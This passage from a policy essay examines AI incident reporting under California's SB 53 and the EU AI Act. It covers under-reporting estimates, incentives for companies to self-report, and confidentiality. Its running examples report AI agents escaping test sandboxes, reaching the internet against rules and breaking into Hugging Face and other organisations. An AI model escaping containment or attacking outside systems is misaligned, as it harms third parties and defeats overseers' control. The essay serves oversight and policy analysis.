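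On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion and accused it of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. These are allegations, but the state would have had less need to press OpenAI for the facts if it had received a full incident report in July.

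### How many harms lie behind 60 reports?

Voluntary collections fill part of the gap. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020 and holds more than 1,000 incidents, mostly drawn from press coverage. A company planning a chatbot for teenagers, for example, can use it to look up what has gone wrong with similar products.

The database's totals are much less useful. One entry may describe a single bad answer, and another an update that reached 500 million people. The totals also depend on press coverage. If AI causes 10,000 harms a year and the press covers one in 100 of them, the database gains 100 entries. If the press covers one in 50 the next year because public interest in AI has grown, the database gains 200, even though the number of harms is the same. Harm in a company's internal tests will not appear until somebody discloses it.

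Medical researchers have studied under-reporting for longer. Doctors in many countries can report suspected side effects of drugs to a national authority, but often don't. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reports with the number of side effects found by other means. The median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent.

If u is the share of harms that nobody reports and R is the number of reports, the number of harms is

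N = R/(1 − u).

With u at 0.94, 60 reports imply 1,000 harms, but the result is very sensitive to u. Half of the studies found rates between 82 and 98 per cent, which would put the number of harms between about 330 and 3,000. The calculation also assumes that each report describes a separate and genuine harm.

The under-reporting rate for drugs may not apply to AI. A doctor who reports a side effect is usually reporting on somebody else's product, while the AI laws rely mainly on the developer, which has more to lose by reporting. That could make under-reporting worse. But a developer has records of what its models did, and a break-in is harder to overlook than a patient's rash. The separate decisions of thousands of doctors also average out, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers, so if one reports nothing, a large share of all incidents may go uncounted.

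When there are few incidents, an absence of reports is also hard to interpret. If 20 reportable incidents took place in California in 2026, and each had an independent 6 per cent chance of being reported to the state, there would be a 29 per cent chance that the state received no reports. A January summary that listed no incidents would therefore be weak evidence that none had occurred.

Regulators could measure under-reporting by looking for incidents themselves, much as the drug researchers did. Suppose auditors examine a random sample of a company's test records and find 20 reportable incidents, and the company had reported five of them. The company then reports about a quarter of its incidents, so 60 reports would imply about 240 incidents. The estimate would be rough with only 20 incidents in the sample, but it would be based on AI incidents rather than medical data.

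### What other companies can learn from a report

The events of July 2026 are good evidence that disclosure spreads knowledge. Ten days after OpenAI's public statement, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. Meta later disclosed incidents as well. The timing suggests that OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to search its records, or at least to do so sooner. A confidential report to California would probably not have had this effect.

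Knowing that an accident is possible may not prevent it. KQED reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and that the model did so and then reached the wider internet. If OpenAI's staff knew about this, they must have thought their own test environment was better. Incident reports reduce ignorance fairly directly, but they correct an error only if people accept that the reports apply to them.

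They also need to know the cause. A report in California needs to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would leave unanswered, including how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Answers from OpenAI and Anthropic could have shown that both companies had trusted a barrier to the internet that failed.

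Some of the most useful reports would concern events that did no harm. In late May, weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI's staff saw an agent break the rules by reaching the internet. None of the laws clearly required the company to report this to anyone. Hennis notes that the EU's code of practice mentions "near misses" three times, although the Act never does. For example, companies that sign the code must reassess their whole safety framework when near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. That requirement could have helped in May, but only if the people responsible had recognised the event as a near miss.

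Lawmakers can make mistakes when they define a reportable incident. An article in Tech Policy Press objects that the Commission's draft guidance concentrates on one-time failures involving a single AI agent. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, and the harm from GPT-4o was spread over many conversations that might not have looked serious individually. Arnold and Llerena make the broader criticism that the American laws make the duty to report depend on whether a model was deceptive or the risk has grown, which a company may need an investigation to find out.

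### Why would a company report itself?

Suppose admitting an incident would cost a company $50 million in lost customers and lawsuits. If the company doesn't report it and somebody finds out, it loses the same $50 million and also pays a fine. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 98 per cent. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $900 million, and reporting would be cheaper if the chance of discovery were above about 5 per cent. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a cover-up usually damages a company's reputation more than an admission does, so the real thresholds probably lie in between. Even so, California's fine by itself would hardly affect the decision.

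If a company's duty to report begins when it discovers an incident, the company also has a reason not to look for incidents. The EU Act partly addresses this by requiring companies to track serious incidents as well as report them. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that companies have an incentive to do a poor risk assessment, or none, if a duty to report depends on that assessment and there is no minimum standard for it.

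OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. It disclosed the intrusion although California's law probably did not require it to. Silence would have been risky because Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack. But OpenAI had also disclosed, the day before its statement, that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-hosting site GitHub. With the German wiki, however, OpenAI's leaders knew for weeks before the company said anything publicly, according to a Reuters report that Hennis cites. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have changed its mind, or it may have wanted its rivals to face the same duty to disclose.

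California and the EU let people report without going through the company. In California, anyone can submit a report through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, although Cal OES must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they warn the attorney general of a specific and substantial danger. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU has a confidential tool for whistleblowers.

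These channels could also help when basic values are the obstacle. Someone convinced that their company is the careful one may sincerely see a model's escape as an interesting research result, while the owner of the server it broke into sees a crime. There is no direct evidence that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic thought this way, but the possibility is a good reason not to let the developer alone decide what counts as an incident.

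### Confidential or public?

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have sent confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. The aviation regulator, the FAA, waives the penalty for someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, provided that no crime or accident was involved and the person had not broken the rules in the previous five years. The FAA also may not use the report itself as evidence against them, except after a crime or accident.

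California's SB 53 copies the confidentiality of aviation incident reporting but not its protection from penalties. It exempts reports from the state's public records law but does not stop the attorney general from using one in a lawsuit. Under the EU's code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is also much weaker than a waiver of penalties. A full waiver for AI companies would be hard to justify, because pilots risk their own lives when they make mistakes, while most victims of a model's attack are outside the company. It would make more sense to protect individual employees, or to waive penalties only for near misses.

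Anonymity is also harder to achieve. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but if California's summary mentioned a model that broke into a company hosting AI models, readers would know whose it was. The state will have to be vague or give up anonymity.

Publication would change what companies report, which is a form of Merton's last factor. Suppose that 100 incidents occur in a year, and that companies would report 60 of them in confidence but only 20 if the reports were public. The regulator would learn more from the 60 confidential reports, but other developers would learn more from the 20 public ones unless the regulator passed on what it learned. If reports fell from 60 to 20, random audits would show whether harm had fallen or companies were only reporting less of it, because in the second case auditors would still find as many incidents as before.

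Another advantage of public reports is that outsiders can find gaps in them. Arnold and Llerena observe that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face intrusion came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

A regulator could get much of the benefit of both systems by taking reports in confidence and quickly publishing the technical lesson from each, without the company's name where possible. SB 53 does not provide for this. It lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention other developers, who may be relying on the same kind of faulty barrier in their own tests.
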